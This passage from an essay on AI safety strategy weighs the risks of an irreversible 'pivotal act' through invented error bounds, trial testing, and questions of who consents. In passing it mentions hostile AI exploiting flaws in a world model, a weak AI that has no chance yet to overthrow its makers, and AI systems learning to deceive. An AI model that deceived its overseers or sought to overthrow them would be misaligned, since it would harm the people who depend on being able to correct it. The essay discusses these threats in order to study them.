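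Yudkowsky doubts this kind of cooperation would be enough. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says a handful of coordinated projects couldn't prevent somebody else from building a deadly AI three months or two years later. He thinks a handful of major governments couldn't either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

Another objection, from one of Critch's commenters, is that a plan with many participants and steps can hide its flaws, and that the extra steps could delay the most careful groups until a careless one overtakes them. How serious this is depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Institutions can replace a lot of software and learn from their mistakes if the change takes many years, but probably not if it takes a few months.

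### Adding up the chances of error

Suppose a group has a verified design for an act that nobody could undo. The following figures are invented. There is a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, a 5% chance that the world model is wrong and a 0.01% chance that the checker accepted a bad proof. If none of these things has happened, and people build and use the design as the model assumes, the act meets a correct specification. For the act to fail from these causes, at least one of the three must have gone wrong, so

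$$P(\text{failure}) \le 2\% + 5\% + 0.01\% = 7.01\%.$$

This limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, the chance of at least one error is about 6.91%, slightly below the limit. The chance of failure could be lower still, because the act can succeed despite an error.

Improving the checker hardly changes the total:

| Improvement | Bound on failure |
|---|---|
| None | 7.01% |
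| A checker ten times as reliable | 7.001% |
| A perfect checker | 7% |
| Half the chance of a wrong specification | 6.01% |
| Half the chance of a wrong world model | 4.51% |

The group should therefore spend most of its effort on the world model. Unfortunately, the 5% is also the hardest figure to justify. A charger company can look up how often its earlier models were wrong, but nobody has a record of earlier pivotal acts. Suppose the group admits there is a one in five chance that it has badly misjudged its model, and that in this case the chance of error is really 50%. The overall chance that the model is wrong is then

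$$0.8\times 5\% + 0.2\times 50\% = 14\%,$$

and the bound on failure rises to 16.01%.

A hostile AI makes the estimate harder, because it would look for a valid design that exploits a flaw in the model. The group would have to count the model as wrong if it contained any such flaw, even one that affects few ordinary designs. The group also couldn't assume that most failures would be harmless, since a hostile AI would prefer the most harmful ones.

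### Trying it at small scale first

The figures look much better for a design that people can test. Suppose a company starts with the same chances of error but builds 100 trial chargers before selling any. The trials have an 80% chance of revealing a wrong specification and a 90% chance of revealing a wrong world model. The chance that an error gets past them is at most

$$0.2\times 2\% + 0.1\times 5\% + 0.01\% = 0.91\%.$$

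If the trials reveal an error, the company has lost 100 chargers and can try again. Even if the trials miss an error, the company can recall the chargers it has sold.

Verified software can go through similar trials in one office or one hospital. A test in a sealed laboratory might show that a nanotechnology device works, but it would show little about how governments would react to the device's use. Yudkowsky also points out that nobody would get to try and fail 1,000 times to destroy the world's GPUs, because people would notice.

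The dispute is sharpest over a design for a safer AI. According to MIRI's version of the list, many problems won't appear naturally until an AI is already dangerous. For example, a weak AI may have no opportunity to overthrow its makers, so testing it may not show what a stronger one would do. The trials might then catch only 10% of the errors in the world model instead of 90%, which would make the calculated bound 4.91%.

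Christiano agrees that people have to succeed the first time it really matters, but he thinks they can learn from experiments before then. For instance, researchers can study how AI systems come to deceive people while the systems are still too weak to do much damage. He is right that these are separate questions, since a group can carry out many experiments before an irreversible act. But the group can lower its estimate of the risk only as far as it has reason to think the experiments resemble the act.

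### When the risk would be worth taking, and who would decide

Whether a 7.01% chance of failure is acceptable depends on what would happen without the act. Suppose failure means catastrophe and success removes the danger completely. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 50% likely if nobody acts should then prefer the act to doing nothing, but someone who thinks it is 5% likely should not. If a successful act would still leave a 10% chance of catastrophe, the total risk could be as high as about 16%, and fewer people would have reason to support the act.

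Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if things continue as they are, so he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a believable bound of 7.01% would be excellent, but he objects that nobody could get one.

The group should also consider waiting. Suppose that in another year it could reduce the chance of a wrong model from 5% to 2%, lowering the bound to 4.01%. If the chance of someone else causing a catastrophe that year is 1%, the total is at most about 5%, and waiting is better. If that chance is 4%, the total could reach about 8%, and acting now looks better. These comparisons are only as reliable as the estimates, and a group that wants to act will be tempted to exaggerate the danger of waiting.

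Other people would have good reason not to leave the decision to the group. A rival government could run the checker itself and accept the 0.01%. To accept the 5%, it would have to examine the world model and perhaps repeat some of the experiments. It might also reject the specification, since a proof that a system does what its owner wants would hardly reassure anyone who fears the owner. Christiano notes that a group powerful enough to restrict everyone's access to computers could also dictate a new world order. Governments would be right to see that power as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

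This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because a hostile response could make the act fail. The group could reduce that risk by letting governments examine its assumptions and help write the specification. But that would reveal its plans, and possibly a dangerous design, to people who might stop the group or copy its work. If the group kept everything secret, fewer people would look for mistakes in the specification and the world model, where almost all of the estimated risk lies.

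One of Critch's commenters objected that seeking wide agreement can also lead to deaths. He compared it to the US ban on unapproved COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but caused much more harm through the lack of testing. Similarly, a group that gives up on a pivotal act can no longer cause a disaster with it, but somebody else's AI might still cause one.

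A hospital can decide for itself whether to accept the risk of running verified software on its own computers, and it can stop using the software if it changes its mind. An irreversible act exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused it, and there is no established way to ask everyone for consent.
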